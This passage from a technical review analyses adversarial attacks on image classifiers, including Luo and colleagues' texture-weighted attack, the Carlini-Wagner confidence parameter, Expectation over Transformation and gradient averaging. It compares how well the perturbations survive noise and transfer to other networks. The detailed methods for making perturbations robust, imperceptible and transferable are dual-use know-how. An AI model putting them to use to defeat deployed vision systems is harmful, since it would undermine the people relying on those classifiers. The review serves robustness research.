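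The first test measured how visible the perturbations were. Each attack ran on the 10,000 test images of each dataset with random target classes, and stopped as soon as the network gave the target label. The table gives the mean distance $D$ at that point.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 44.78 | 51.98 |
| L-BFGS | 58.23 | 69.12 |
| Iterative gradient sign | 65.23 | 78.23 |
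| JSMA | 80.34 | 92.25 |

Their attack needed the shortest distance on both datasets, which is unsurprising because it is the only one of the four that uses $D$ to choose pixels. The comparison confirms that the greedy procedure works, but it does not show that the perturbations are harder for people to see. As evidence of that, the paper gives eight sets of example images, in which the authors judge their own perturbations the hardest to see and JSMA's the easiest. They also treat the agreement between this judgement and the distances as support for the distance measure, but they ran no study with viewers.

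All four attacks have larger distances on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, both in the chart and in the figures the text quotes for the paper's new method. But according to the discussion, distances are larger on MNIST, which makes it the harder dataset to attack, because the digits have large uniform backgrounds and the MNIST network is more accurate. The labels may be swapped somewhere, or the claim may take image size into account. $D$ is a sum over an image's values, of which there are 3,072 in CIFAR-10 and 784 in MNIST. Dividing by these counts gives the new attack a distance per value of 0.017 on CIFAR-10 and 0.057 on MNIST. The paper does not make this argument, though, and the sums alone cannot show which dataset is harder.

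### Survival under noise and compression

For the robustness test, Luo and colleagues gave every attack the same limit, $D_{max} = 70$, which they chose because changes below it would not attract much attention. They report results only for CIFAR-10 and say that those for MNIST were similar. The table gives the survival rates under Gaussian noise, in percent. The last column shows the rate from the formula for a flat boundary when every example lies 0.1 inside the target class, and is not from the paper.

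| Noise σ | Luo and colleagues | JSMA | L-BFGS | Iterative gradient sign | Flat boundary at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98.5 | 98.25 | 86.8 | 82.5 | 97.7 |
| 0.10 | 94.0 | 88.5 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 84.1 |
| 0.15 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 62.6 | 64.0 | 74.8 |
| 0.20 | 68.5 | 55.12 | 50.8 | 42.5 | 69.1 |
| 0.25 | 62.0 | 33.2 | 28.6 | 21.5 | 65.5 |

The new attack had the highest survival rate at every noise level. Its lead over JSMA was only a quarter of a point at σ = 0.05 but almost 29 points at σ = 0.25, where the three baselines averaged 27.8%. (The paper says about 26%.)

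Its rates are also close to those for a flat boundary 0.1 away, except at σ = 0.10. The match is only approximate because real examples lie at many different distances from the boundary, but it suggests that the attack moved typical examples a modest distance into the target class. With a single rival and a flat boundary, an example on the target side keeps its label more than half the time, however strong the noise. All three baselines fell well below half at σ = 0.25, so their examples must have had several rival classes, or a boundary that curves around them so that noise can push them back out of the target class.

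Luo and colleagues also tested JPEG compression, Gaussian blur, and changes in contrast and brightness, and their attack performed best under all four. With JPEG compression, 76% of its examples kept the target label, compared with 52.3% for the gradient-sign attack.

JSMA came second in these tests, although its perturbations were the easiest to see. The paper's explanation is that JSMA makes large changes to a few pixels, which can tolerate more noise, while the gradient-sign attack makes small changes everywhere, which noise easily alters. This is plausible for JPEG compression, which discards faint detail. It is less convincing for Gaussian noise, because in the previous section's linear analysis the chance of a flip depends on the margin, the slope and the strength of the noise, not on how the perturbation is spread over the pixels. A likelier reason is that JSMA moves in large steps,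 so the step that changes the label can also carry the image well past the boundary. A wide margin would then explain JSMA's result too, but the paper does not report the margins or gaps that any attack reached in these tests.

### What the comparison cannot separate

The survival rate counts only the examples that reached the target label before the disturbance. Many JSMA and gradient-sign attempts must have failed to do so within the distance limit of 70, because on CIFAR-10 the two attacks had needed mean distances of 92.25 and 78.23 just to change the label. The rate excludes those images. If the labels of the two datasets were in fact swapped, the gradient-sign attack's mean would fall to 65.23, but JSMA's would still exceed the limit at 80.34.

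In an invented example, one attack reaches the target label on 90 of 100 images, and 54 of those survive the noise, a rate of 60%. Another reaches it on only 30 images, and 21 survive, a rate of 70%. The second attack has the better survival rate, but the first produces more than twice as many examples that still work. Luo and colleagues do not report success rates at the limit of 70. Since their attack needed the shortest distance, it probably succeeded most often, and counting the failures would probably have widened its lead. But the attacks were in effect tested on different sets of images, with JSMA's set limited to the images easiest for it to attack.

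The new attack also had much more distance left than L-BFGS after the label changed. On average, it reached the target label at 51.98, which left 18 units, or 35% of the distance already used, to move further into the target class. L-BFGS had less than one unit left. Any attack with 18 units left could have built a lead over the strongest rival class, whatever its objective. The paper does not say whether the baselines continued to the limit after they succeeded, or how L-BFGS, which looks for the nearest adversarial example, could have done so.

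At least three things therefore differ between the new attack and the baselines. The new attack maximises the probability gap, places its changes in textured areas where they count less toward the distance limit, and has more of that limit left after the label flips. The experiments change all three at once. Isolating the effect of the gap would require running the same greedy procedure twice with the same limit, ranking pixels by the gradient of the gap in one run and by the gradient of the target's probability alone in the other. A third run with the gap objective and an L2 limit would show how much depends on the distance measure. The published results support the complete attack under its own measure of visibility, but they are weak evidence that tracking the strongest rival made the examples survive.

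The comparison also omits the most obvious baseline, the Carlini-Wagner attack, which already let an attacker set a minimum lead for the target class over its strongest rival through the confidence parameter κ. None of the three baselines used has a comparable setting. A fair test would raise κ until the mean distance reached 70 and then compare survival rates.

The 2018 paper justifies its objective with the overly strong claim that previous attacks "only" maximised the probability of the target class. JSMA also favours lowering the other classes, the Carlini-Wagner objective compares the target with its strongest rival, and Carlini and Wagner had already tested the probability gap itself as one of seven candidate objectives. The paper's new contributions were using the gap to make examples tolerate noise and using a distance based on texture.

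At the strongest noise tested, σ = 0.25, a typical noise vector on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of 13.9, while the limit of 70 keeps the attack's perturbation below 6. Noise that strong can also make a network misclassify ordinary photographs. Kurakin and colleagues photographed unaltered prints alongside the altered ones for this reason, but Luo and colleagues report no results for clean images under noise. If heavy noise pushed this network's predictions towards one class, examples aimed at that class would keep working whatever their margin, and a table of averages would not show this.

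### Later uses of the distance, and a re-run

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) averages the distance over successful adversarial examples, under the name Perturbation Sensitivity Distance. It is one of the paper's three measures of visibility, alongside the average size of the perturbation in a chosen norm and a standard index of visual similarity. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) adapts the idea to tables, which have no neighbouring pixels, by dividing the change to each numerical column by that column's standard deviation over the whole dataset. Changing a value by 1 then counts as 0.5 in a column with a standard deviation of 2 and 0.1 in a column with a standard deviation of 10. The measure still gives more weight to changes where values normally vary little, but it no longer has anything to do with contrast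 masking.

The original formula works poorly at sharp edges. Suppose the left two columns of a 3-by-3 patch have the value 0.2 and the right column has 0.8, as at the side of a door frame. The standard deviation is 0.28, so the sensitivity is 3.5, lower than in the textured patch above. But the centre pixel sits in a uniform vertical line, where an odd dot is easy to see. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the standard deviation separately along the row and the column, using the pixel and its two neighbours in each direction, and take the smaller one. In this patch the column's standard deviation is zero, so their attack cannot change the pixel. For colour images, they also scale a pixel's three values together instead of changing them independently, which alters its brightness more than its hue.

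Croce and Hein turn these numbers into a separate limit for every pixel, so the attack cannot make up for a large change to one pixel by changing another less. The limits make attacks considerably harder. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 88.38% accuracy, their unrestricted search reduced accuracy to 2.2% by changing at most 10 of the 1,024 pixels. With the limits and up to 100 pixels, the same search reduced it only to 52.4%, and a gradient-based version reached 27.6%. They describe their approach as a significant improvement on perturbing regions of high variance and support this with example images. Their numerical comparisons are with other sparse attacks. Their search stops as soon as the label changes, so it does not try to build a lead.

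Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) object in *GreedyFool* that visibility depends on background brightness as well as texture. In the model they use, a change is visible above 3 levels out of 255 when the brightest value nearby is a mid-grey 127, above 6 next to pure white, and above 20 where everything nearby is black. The 2018 distance could be the same for a change of 10 levels in a mid-grey patch and in a nearly black one, although people would see only the first. Human eyes are also more sensitive to green than to red or blue, so *GreedyFool* weights the same change about five times as heavily in the green channel as in the blue one. Its measure combines these factors but still divides by the local standard deviation.

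Liu and colleagues also re-ran the 2018 attack on CIFAR-10 with a different network, DenseNet, and compared it with their own attack and with one that changes a single pixel. Sixty participants had five seconds per image to score how different it looked from the original, from 0 (no difference) to 10 (complete difference). There were 150 images per attack, made from 15 originals and 10 target classes. Liu and colleagues' attack had the lowest average score in every class and the single-pixel attack had the highest in most, so the 2018 attack came second in most classes.

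On their combined measure, Liu and colleagues also report smaller losses than the 2018 attack, but not for every class. For dogs, the 2018 attack scored 0.53 and theirs 1.01. They designed the measure and their attack optimises it, so the viewers' scores are better evidence. The re-run is also harder to interpret because they describe the 2018 attack as a black-box method that uses only the network's outputs, while the published version needs the gradient of the gap and therefore white-box access. Their implementation may have estimated the gradient some other way, or ranked pixels differently.

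Like perturbation priority, their own attack divides the benefit of changing a pixel by how visible the change is, but it defines the benefit as the change in a single class's probability. In a targeted attack that class is the target, so the calculation leaves out the strongest rival. They added no noise to the images before classifying them, so the comparison tests how visible the 2018 attack's perturbations are but not how well they tolerate noise.

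## What a wider margin costs in perturbation size

An attack that continues after the label flips adds distortion with each further step. For a linear classifier, simple arithmetic gives the exact distortion needed for a chosen noise tolerance. For real networks, the best evidence comes from experiments that run the same attack at several values of the confidence parameter κ.

### The distance that a survival rate requires

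Moving straight away from the boundary with rival $j$ widens a linear classifier's margin by $\|w_t - w_j\|$ per unit of distance. Adding κ to the margin therefore takes an extra distance of

$$d = \frac{\kappa}{\|w_t - w_j\|}$$

Turning the flip-rate formula around gives the distance that a survival rate requires. To keep its target label with probability $s$ against one rival, an example must lie this far past the boundary:

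$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(s)$$

For 99% survival, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, so with noise of σ = 0.25 the example must be 0.58 from the decision boundary. The noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 13.9, roughly 24 times that distance. The table keeps σ = 0.25 and the slope of 4 from the earlier example. Its last column adds 0.33, the mean L2 distance Carlini and Wagner's attack needed to reach a random target class on CIFAR-10.

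| Survival rate | Distance past the boundary | Margin needed | Total L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 1.28 | 0.65 |
| 99% | 0.58 | 2.33 | 0.91 |
| 99.9% | 0.77 | 3.09 | 1.10 |
| 99.99% | 0.93 | 3.72 | 1.26 |

The first 0.32 of extra distance raises survival by 40 percentage points, while the last 0.16 raises it by less than 0.1 points. At σ = 0.05, 99% survival requires only 0.12 of extra distance.

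The extra distance is the same however far the original image was from the boundary, so the relative increase in perturbation size varies. Adding 0.58 to Carlini and Wagner's mean distances nearly triples the perturbation on CIFAR-10, but increases it by 60% on ImageNet (from 0.96 to 1.54) and by a third on MNIST (from 1.76 to 2.34).

### Why real networks need more

The required distance grows slowly with the number of rivals. If nine rivals are equally far away, the union bound guarantees 99% survival at a distance of 3.06σ, or 0.77 in the example. With 999 rivals, the same guarantee requires 4.26σ, or 1.07.

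An image may also have to move more than 0.58 past the point where it enters the target class to end up 0.58 from every boundary. Suppose it enters at a corner where two boundaries meet at a right angle. It must then move 0.82 from the corner to be 0.58 from both. If the boundaries meet at 60 degrees instead, it must move 1.16.

Curvature increases the perturbation needed. In the earlier curved example, noise lowered the average margin by 1.92, so keeping 99% of the labels would take a starting margin of 4.25 instead of 2.33, and a distance of 1.06 instead of 0.58.

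Attacks also rarely take the shortest path. A gradient-sign step changes every pixel value by the same amount, whatever its effect on the margin. If the weights follow a bell curve, such a step gains only about 80% as much margin per unit of L2 distance as the best direction, so reaching a depth of 0.58 takes an L2 distance of 0.73.

A change of slope inside the target class is less harmful. If the margin rises more slowly there, the perturbation must go farther to reach a given κ, but noise also moves the margin less, so the distance needed for a given survival rate stays about the same.

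### The same κ, very different distances

Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, measured distortion at κ = 0 and κ = 30 with the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. For each network design, they trained ten networks from different random starting points, built adversarial examples on each one and tried them on the other nine. They used images that both networks in a pair labelled correctly, and counted an example as transferring if the second network also mislabelled it. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for networks trained with SGD or Adam. The last column, which is not from the paper, divides the 30-logit increase in κ by the increase in L2 distance.

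| Network and training | Mean L2, κ = 0 | Mean L2, κ = 30 | Transfer, κ = 0 | Transfer, κ = 30 | Logits per unit of L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 0.178 | 0.991 | 3.85% | 82.91% | 37 |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 0.141 | 0.265 | 3.13% | 25.08% | 242 |
| VGG-11, SGD | 0.303 | 1.185 | 6.32% | 95.06% | 34 |
| VGG-11, Adam | 0.232 | 0.369 | 1.94% | 5.93% | 219 |
| VGG-11 with batch normalisation, SGD | 0.240 | 1.044 | 3.35% | 86.82% | 37 |
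| VGG-11 with batch normalisation, Adam | 0.201 | 0.462 | 1.42% | 8.53% | 115 |

(The paper's counts of generated and transferred examples for VGG-11 with SGD appear in each other's columns, but the percentage matches them once they change places.)

On the SGD networks, κ = 30 multiplied the distortion by about four to six and made most examples transfer. On the Adam networks, the same κ added much less distance and made far fewer examples transfer. The formula $d = \kappa/\|w_t - w_j\|$ may explain the difference. The margin rose three to seven times as steeply on an Adam network as on an SGD network, so a margin of 30 logits put an example only a short way past the boundary.

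Results from a fixed-budget attack support this reading. Ravikumar and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many gradient-sign steps from a random starting point, with a limit of 8 levels out of 255. On ResNet-18, the perturbations had an L2 length of about 1.4 with either training algorithm, and the examples transferred 89.89% of the time between SGD networks and 98.19% between Adam networks. On VGG-11, the Adam networks resisted better, but PGD examples still transferred 51.84% of the time, compared with 5.93% for the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 30.

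The unequal distances that κ = 30 produced also weaken one of the paper's conclusions. At that setting, 88.31% of ResNet-18 examples transferred from SGD networks to Adam networks, but only 14.88% transferred in the opposite direction. Ravikumar and colleagues argue from this asymmetry that combining both kinds of network would make a group more diverse and so more robust. With PGD, however, the two rates were 91.63% and 95.34%, so for ResNet-18 most of the asymmetry seems to come from the unequal distances.

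Samavatian and colleagues measure confidence with a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the top logit exceeds the average logit. They made three adversarial versions of one picture. The version with a Z-score of 4.18 had low distortion. The version at 12 had more, though they judged it still invisible to the naked eye, and pushing the score beyond 12 increased the distortion sharply. Because they used only one picture, the illustration doesn't show where distortion would rise sharply for other images. Multiplying every logit by 10 leaves the Z-score unchanged, which avoids the scale problem of κ, but the maximum Z-score depends on the number of classes and is 3 for ten classes.

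### Tolerance of a different network

Switching to another network moves the boundary instead of the image, so an example that tolerates noise may still fail there.

Suppose two linear classifiers have boundaries equally far from the original photograph, but the shortest paths to them differ in direction by an angle $\varphi$. An attack that moves straight towards one boundary must go $1/\cos\varphi$ times as far to cross the other, which is twice as far at 60 degrees and 5.8 times as far at 80 degrees. Noise tolerance adds a fixed distance to the perturbation, while transfer can multiply its whole length. The perturbations in the ResNet-18 examples from SGD networks grew 5.6-fold before 83% of the examples transferred, which is about the increase an 80-degree angle would require if the angle were the only difference between the networks.

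Carlini and Wagner tested transfer on MNIST by training two networks on separate halves of the training data and raising κ from 0 to 40. The transfer rate rose linearly until κ reached about 20, then stayed near 100%. When the second network was instead trained by defensive distillation, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40. A plausible reason is that the distilled network's boundary lies farther out, since direct attacks on it needed a mean L2 distance of 2.2 for a random target, compared with 1.76 on the ordinary network.

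Raising κ further eventually lowers the transfer rate. In *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2018) used the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a general technique for splitting up an optimisation problem. Their attack alternates between reducing the distortion and raising the margin. At each κ they generated 9,000 MNIST examples on an ordinary network and tried them on a distilled one. Almost none transferred when κ was small. The transfer rate peaked at κ = 50, where it was nearly 98% for average-case targets, and then fell for both average-case and worst-case targets. They explain that at very large κ the attack has difficulty producing examples even on the undefended network.

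Ravikumar and colleagues' transfer rate, like the survival rate, leaves out failed attempts, so it would hide most of any drop in the attack's success rate. This makes little difference at κ = 30, where the attack on their CIFAR-10 networks still succeeded almost as often as at κ = 0.

The κ values that worked on MNIST produced little transfer on ImageNet. In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) built untargeted examples on Inception v3 and tested them on three other networks, using the 767 photographs that all four networks labelled correctly. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, raising κ from 20 to 40 increased transfer from 3.0% to 5.1% on VGG-16 and from 0.9% to 1.7% on ResNet-152. An iterative gradient-sign attack with much larger perturbations reached only 10.6% at κ = 40.

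### Pixels that run out of room

The trouble above κ = 50 may come partly from the limits on pixel values. Once a pixel is fully white or black, widening the margin further requires changing other pixels that affect the margin less.

Suppose the margin starts at 0 and depends on two pixels. Brightening the pixel with a value of 0.9 raises the margin by 4 per unit, and brightening the pixel with a value of 0.4 raises it by 1 per unit. If pixel values could exceed 1, the smallest perturbation that reaches a margin of 1 would raise the pixels by 0.24 and 0.06, an L2 distance of 0.24. But the brighter pixel can rise by only 0.1, which adds 0.4 to the margin. The other pixel has to rise by 0.6 to add the rest, which increases the distance to 0.61. Both pixels are then at their maximum, so no perturbation can raise the margin above 1.

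MNIST images are especially prone to this problem because most of their pixels are already nearly black or white and can change in only one direction. The optimiser may also slow down, because both the ADMM attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack write each pixel as a tanh function of a new variable, and the same small step in that variable changes a pixel at 0.99 about 25 times less than a pixel at 0.5.

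### Counting the cost in colour

*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) criticises the L0 and L2 measures for treating every change as equally important and ignoring how pixels relate to their neighbours. Luo and colleagues' distance corrects for texture, and Zhao, Liu and Larson correct for colour.

On a patch of nearly pure green, they show that random noise of up to 15 levels either way is visible in the green channel but not in the blue. They measure colour difference with CIEDE2000, an international standard formula that compares two colours by lightness, chroma (colour strength) and hue, with weights from large studies of human vision. They calculate this difference at every pixel and take the L2 norm of the results.

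PerC-C&W is the Carlini-Wagner attack with this colour distance in place of L2. PerC-AL avoids the search over the constant $c$. Each of its steps lowers the classification loss if the image does not yet fool the network, and otherwise lowers the colour distance. The table gives the mean colour distance over 1,000 photographs in untargeted attacks on Inception v3.

| Attack | κ = 0 | κ = 20 | κ = 40 |
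|---|---|---|---|
| PerC-AL | 26.62 | 75.43 | 115.17 |
| PerC-C&W | 33.00 | 90.86 | 136.22 |
| DDN | 46.51 | 150.68 | 238.37 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 54.17 | 159.00 | 241.92 |
| Iterative gradient sign | 255.92 | 375.74 | 576.06 |

For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the first 20 logits of margin added 105 units of colour distance and the next 20 added 83, so the distance added per logit did not rise in this range. The attack still succeeded on every image, while DDN's success rate fell to 98.1% at κ = 40. Returns diminish in the linear model for a different reason, because each extra unit of distance there improves survival less than the last.

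PerC-AL at κ = 40 had a smaller colour distance than the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 20. The colour-based attacks look worse by L2. In the targeted tests at κ = 0, PerC-C&W had a mean L2 of 1.22, against 0.92 for the original Carlini-Wagner attack, but a colour distance of 67.79 against 114.36. The choice of attack therefore depends on whether the attacker wants to limit visibility or L2.

A colour distance of 242 over a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels is a root-mean-square difference of about 0.8 per pixel (242 divided by 299). *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives the usual scale for CIEDE2000, on which a difference below 1 is imperceptible, one between 1 and 2 is visible on close examination, and one between 2 and 10 is visible at a glance. By that scale, the average pixel in the Carlini-Wagner examples at κ = 40 looks unchanged. But if the attack put all its changes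 into a tenth of the pixels, the typical difference there would be about 2.6, which is visible at a glance. The scale is meant for comparing two flat colours, so it is only a rough guide to scattered changes in a photograph.

Zhao, Liu and Larson also tested whether the examples survived JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, which rounds colour values to fewer levels. Raising κ from 20 to 40 improved survival overall. At equal κ, PerC-C&W produced more robust examples than the Carlini-Wagner attack in every case, and PerC-AL consistently did better than DDN. The colour-based PerC attacks probably did better because, like JSMA, they can make larger changes to individual values. The gradient-sign attack's examples survived best but had the most visible changes. The researchers did not test Gaussian noise.

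Neither ordinary nor colour-based perturbations hide well in smooth areas with little colour, such as a grey wall. In other areas, the colour correction can be combined with one for texture. When the researchers also gave less weight to changes in textured areas, PerC-AL moved its changes from smooth regions to textured ones.

Another perceptual measure can change the ranking. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) compared untargeted attacks on ImageNet and introduced one that confines its changes to fine detail. PerC-AL, which was designed to keep colour distance small, had the smallest at 90.62, against 124.32 for the fine-detail attack and 152.51 for Carlini-Wagner. But PerC-AL distorted the images' coarse, low-frequency content the most, scoring 1.59 against 0.67 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.06 for the fine-detail attack.

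### Reading the trade-off curve

A useful comparison plots survival against distortion at a stated noise level, with one point for each κ or budget. Plotting survival against κ alone would mislead, as the SGD and Adam networks show. For the similar problem of comparing defences, *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) recommends running the Carlini-Wagner attack at several values of κ, grouping the examples by L2 distortion, and comparing the defences within each group.

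The target's probability is no better as a horizontal axis. In *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017), raising κ from 0 to 4 increased the examples' confidence from about 50% to over 90%, leaving little room for it to rise at larger κ. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) also found that average confidence on CIFAR-10 did not rise consistently with κ.

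The curve is incomplete without the share of images on which the attack succeeded. The table below compares three stopping rules under the linear model with one rival and σ = 0.25, using the five images from the earlier example, whose nearest errors were 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0 away. The attacker has an L2 budget of 2.

| Stopping rule | Images that qualify | Mean L2 distortion | Survival rate | Expected survivors out of 5 |
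|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the boundary | 4 | 1.08 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Stop 0.58 past the boundary | 3 | 1.38 | 99% | 3.0 |
| Use the whole budget | 4 | 2.00 | 91% | 3.7 |

Requiring a depth of 0.58 gives the best survival rate, partly because it discards the image whose nearest error is 1.9 away. Using the whole budget keeps that image, which survives 66% of the time, so it yields more working examples despite a lower survival rate. It also distorts the images 45% more on average, and most of the extra distortion is wasted on images that were already safe from the noise. Which rule is better depends on whether the attacker needs many working examples or inconspicuous ones.

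The curve flattens at a different point depending on the noise level. At σ = 0.05, nearly all the gain comes within the first 0.12 past the boundary, so a large κ seems to add distortion for little benefit. At σ = 0.25, the same κ may be barely enough. A full sweep can be slow, since the 2017 noise-reduction paper reports that the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack takes about five minutes per ImageNet example and the L-infinity version about 40. Luo and colleagues tested five noise levels but only one distortion limit, 70, so their results give one point on each of five curves.

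## Optimising over the noise itself instead of the margin at one point

The confidence parameter κ controls the margin at a single point, the adversarial image itself. Noise then moves the image elsewhere, and the margin there depends on how the network behaves around that point. Some attacks therefore examine the surroundings while they build the example. If $m$ is the logit margin and $x'$ the altered image, an attack can maximise any of these:

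$$m(x') \qquad\quad E_{\varepsilon}\big[m(x'+\varepsilon)\big] \qquad\quad \min_{\|n\| \le \rho} m(x'+n)$$

From left to right, the three quantities are the margin at the image, its average over random noise ε, and the lowest margin within a distance ρ of the image. A stricter approach is to prove that the margin is positive everywhere in some region.

For a linear classifier with one rival, the same image is best under all three expressions. Noise with zero mean leaves the average margin unchanged, and the lowest margin within ρ is the margin at the image minus ρ times the slope, which is the same everywhere. The extra computation helps only if the margin is nonlinear, several rivals are close, or the disturbance does more than add symmetrical noise.

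In the earlier example, one rival trails the target class by 2 logits with a slope of 4, and the other trails by 3 with a slope of 8. Within a distance of 0.3, the target's lead can fall to 0.8 over the first rival and 0.6 over the second. An attack on the lowest margin within that distance would push down the second rival, although the first is stronger at the image itself.

Curvature in the margin can change which image is chosen. The two invented candidates below each have 3,072 values and a slope of 4, and the noise has σ = 0.25. Their average margins come from the earlier approximation for curved margins.

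| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at the image | 4 | 2 |
| Mean second derivative per value | −0.04 | −0.002 |
| Average margin under noise | 0.16 | 1.81 |
| Approximate flip rate | 44% | 3.5% |

An attack that widens the margin at the image prefers A, while an attack on the average prefers B.

### Expectation over Transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made the average over disturbances the attack's objective. The attacker first chooses a distribution $T$ of transformations, such as rotations, changes of brightness or added noise. The method, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), then solves

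$$\text{maximise } \; E_{g \sim T}\Big[\ln P_t(g(x')) - \lambda\,\big\|\text{LAB}(g(x')) - \text{LAB}(g(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

where $g$ is a transformation drawn from $T$, $P_t$ is the target's probability and λ sets the weight on distortion. LAB is a colour space in which ordinary distance roughly matches the difference people see. The formula compares the two images after the transformation, because that is what the classifier and any onlooker receive. This matters most when $x$ is the colour pattern on a solid object and $g$ produces a picture of that object from some angle.

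Nobody can compute the average exactly, so each step draws a few transformations, averages their gradients and moves the image accordingly. The next step draws new ones. Many of the transformations have the form $g(x) = Ax + b$, where the matrix $A$ rearranges or blends pixels and $b$ adds a constant or noise. The chain rule then gives the gradient for one draw:

$$\nabla_{x'} \ln P_t(Ax'+b) = A^{\top}\,\nabla \ln P_t \,\big|_{Ax'+b}$$

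If $A$ rotates the image, $A^{\top}$ rotates the network's gradient back to line up with the original image. If $A$ erases some pattern of pixels, $A^{\top}$ removes that pattern from the gradient too, so the attack doesn't distort the image in ways that $A$ would erase.

The logarithm also makes the attack focus on the noise draws that defeat it. Each draw's gradient with respect to the smoothed logit margin is proportional to $1 - P_t$, so a draw in which the target has probability 0.01 produces a gradient 99 times as large as one in which it has probability 0.99. Averaging the probability gap would instead give little weight to draws in which the target's probability is close to zero, because the gap is almost flat there.

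For flat images, Athalye and colleagues drew every setting uniformly from these ranges, which approximate printing a picture and photographing it:

| Transformation | Range |
|---|---|
| Rescaling | 0.9 to 1.4 times |
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° |
| Brightness shift (0-to-1 scale) | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Gaussian noise, σ | 0 to 0.1 |
| Shift in position | anywhere within the frame |

They attacked Inception v3 with the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, each with a random target class, and tested every result under 1,000 fresh transformations. On average, the network gave the target label 96.4% of the time and the correct label 0.9% of the time. It labelled the unaltered images correctly in 70.0% of the same tests. Unlike the survival rate, which leaves out failures, the 96.4% is an average over all 1,000 images, including any on which the attack did poorly.

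The solid objects were harder. The researchers took ten 3D models, including a barrel, a sofa and a taxi, and gave each 20 random target classes. They averaged the loss over 40 rendered views per step, reusing up to 80% of the views from one step to the next because rendering is slow. Over 100 new views of each object, the network gave the target label 83.4% of the time on average, with some objects doing much worse than others. The mean distortion per pixel was about 100 times that of the flat images. For each object and target, they tried four values of λ and kept the smallest that still gave the target label in over 90% of held-out views. (This looks like a slip for the largest, because a larger λ keeps the distortion lower.)

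Two of the objects were 3D-printed after optimisation over a distribution that also covered camera noise, lighting between half and double strength, and errors in the printed colours. In 100 photographs of each, the network gave the turtle its target label, "rifle", 82% of the time and its correct label 2% of the time. It labelled the baseball "espresso", the target, 59% of the time and correctly 10% of the time. It labelled unaltered prints of both correctly every time.

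When the target label failed, the classifier usually chose a class similar to the target. It labelled the turtle a revolver or a holster, and the baseball coffee or a bakery. The strongest rival of a well-made example may therefore not be the original class. Pushing the image further from "turtle" would not widen its lead over "revolver".

Athalye and colleagues give no guarantee that an EOT example will tolerate disturbances outside the distribution the attacker chose. A wider distribution generally requires a larger perturbation. For example, tolerating rotation, shifting and rescaling together takes more distortion than tolerating only rotations of up to 30°. Some distributions are impossible to tolerate, such as one that replaces every pixel with a random value. Athalye and colleagues did not test a high-κ attack on the same transformations, so their results show that EOT works but not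 how much of the tolerance a wide margin alone would have provided.

### Averaging gradients over Gaussian noise

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, averaged over Gaussian noise alone, and did so to help examples fool other networks. They suspected that a network's gradient contains a lot of local fluctuation that other networks do not share. Their variance-reduced attack therefore replaces the gradient at the image with an average over noisy copies:

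$$G = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla J(x' + \xi_i), \qquad \xi_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $J$ is the cross-entropy of the correct class, which an untargeted attack raises. The method is otherwise the iterative gradient-sign attack, with $G$ in place of the ordinary gradient. If the gradient's fluctuations at the noisy copies were independent, averaging over 20 copies would reduce them by a factor of about 4.5 and leave the shared part of the gradient intact.

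In the ImageNet comparison, both attacks had 100 gradient calculations per image and a perturbation limit of 15 levels out of 255. The plain attack took 100 small steps, and the averaging attack took five larger steps with 20 noisy copies each, at σ = 15 levels. The table gives the percentage of images that a second network mislabelled.

| Built on, tested on | Plain gradient | Averaged gradient |
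|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 | 50.1 | 80.6 |
| DenseNet-121, ResNet-34 | 59.9 | 87.2 |
| ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 | 51.5 | 76.4 |
| VGG-13, ResNet-152 | 14.3 | 33.5 |

Averaging can therefore need no more computation than the plain attack if the attacker takes fewer steps. But the noise strength needs tuning. The best σ was about 15 levels for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161. Weaker noise smooths too little, and stronger noise pulls the averaged gradient away from the gradient that matters near the image. Averaging did almost nothing for examples built on LeNet, a small network with only 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its boundaries presumably differ from those of better networks in more than fine detail. Wu and colleagues also tried the Carlini-Wagner loss and found no advantage over cross-entropy, which they attributed to their fixed limit on perturbation size.

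They then tested whether the examples survived rotation, Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur and JPEG compression. They built the examples on DenseNet-121, classified them with ResNet-34 and measured the destruction rate, the share of successful examples that returned to the correct label. The averaged examples were much more robust under all four disturbances, even though the attack had averaged only over Gaussian noise. They concluded that robustness to one disturbance can carry over to others.

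That conclusion is plausible, but a wide margin would produce the same result. An attack that fooled ResNet-34 on 87.2% of images instead of 59.9% probably also pushed its successful examples further past the boundary, which helps against any disturbance. Wu and colleagues do not report the margins. The test also mixes the effect of a new network with that of the disturbance, and it counts any wrong label as a success.

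### A margin at twenty nearby points

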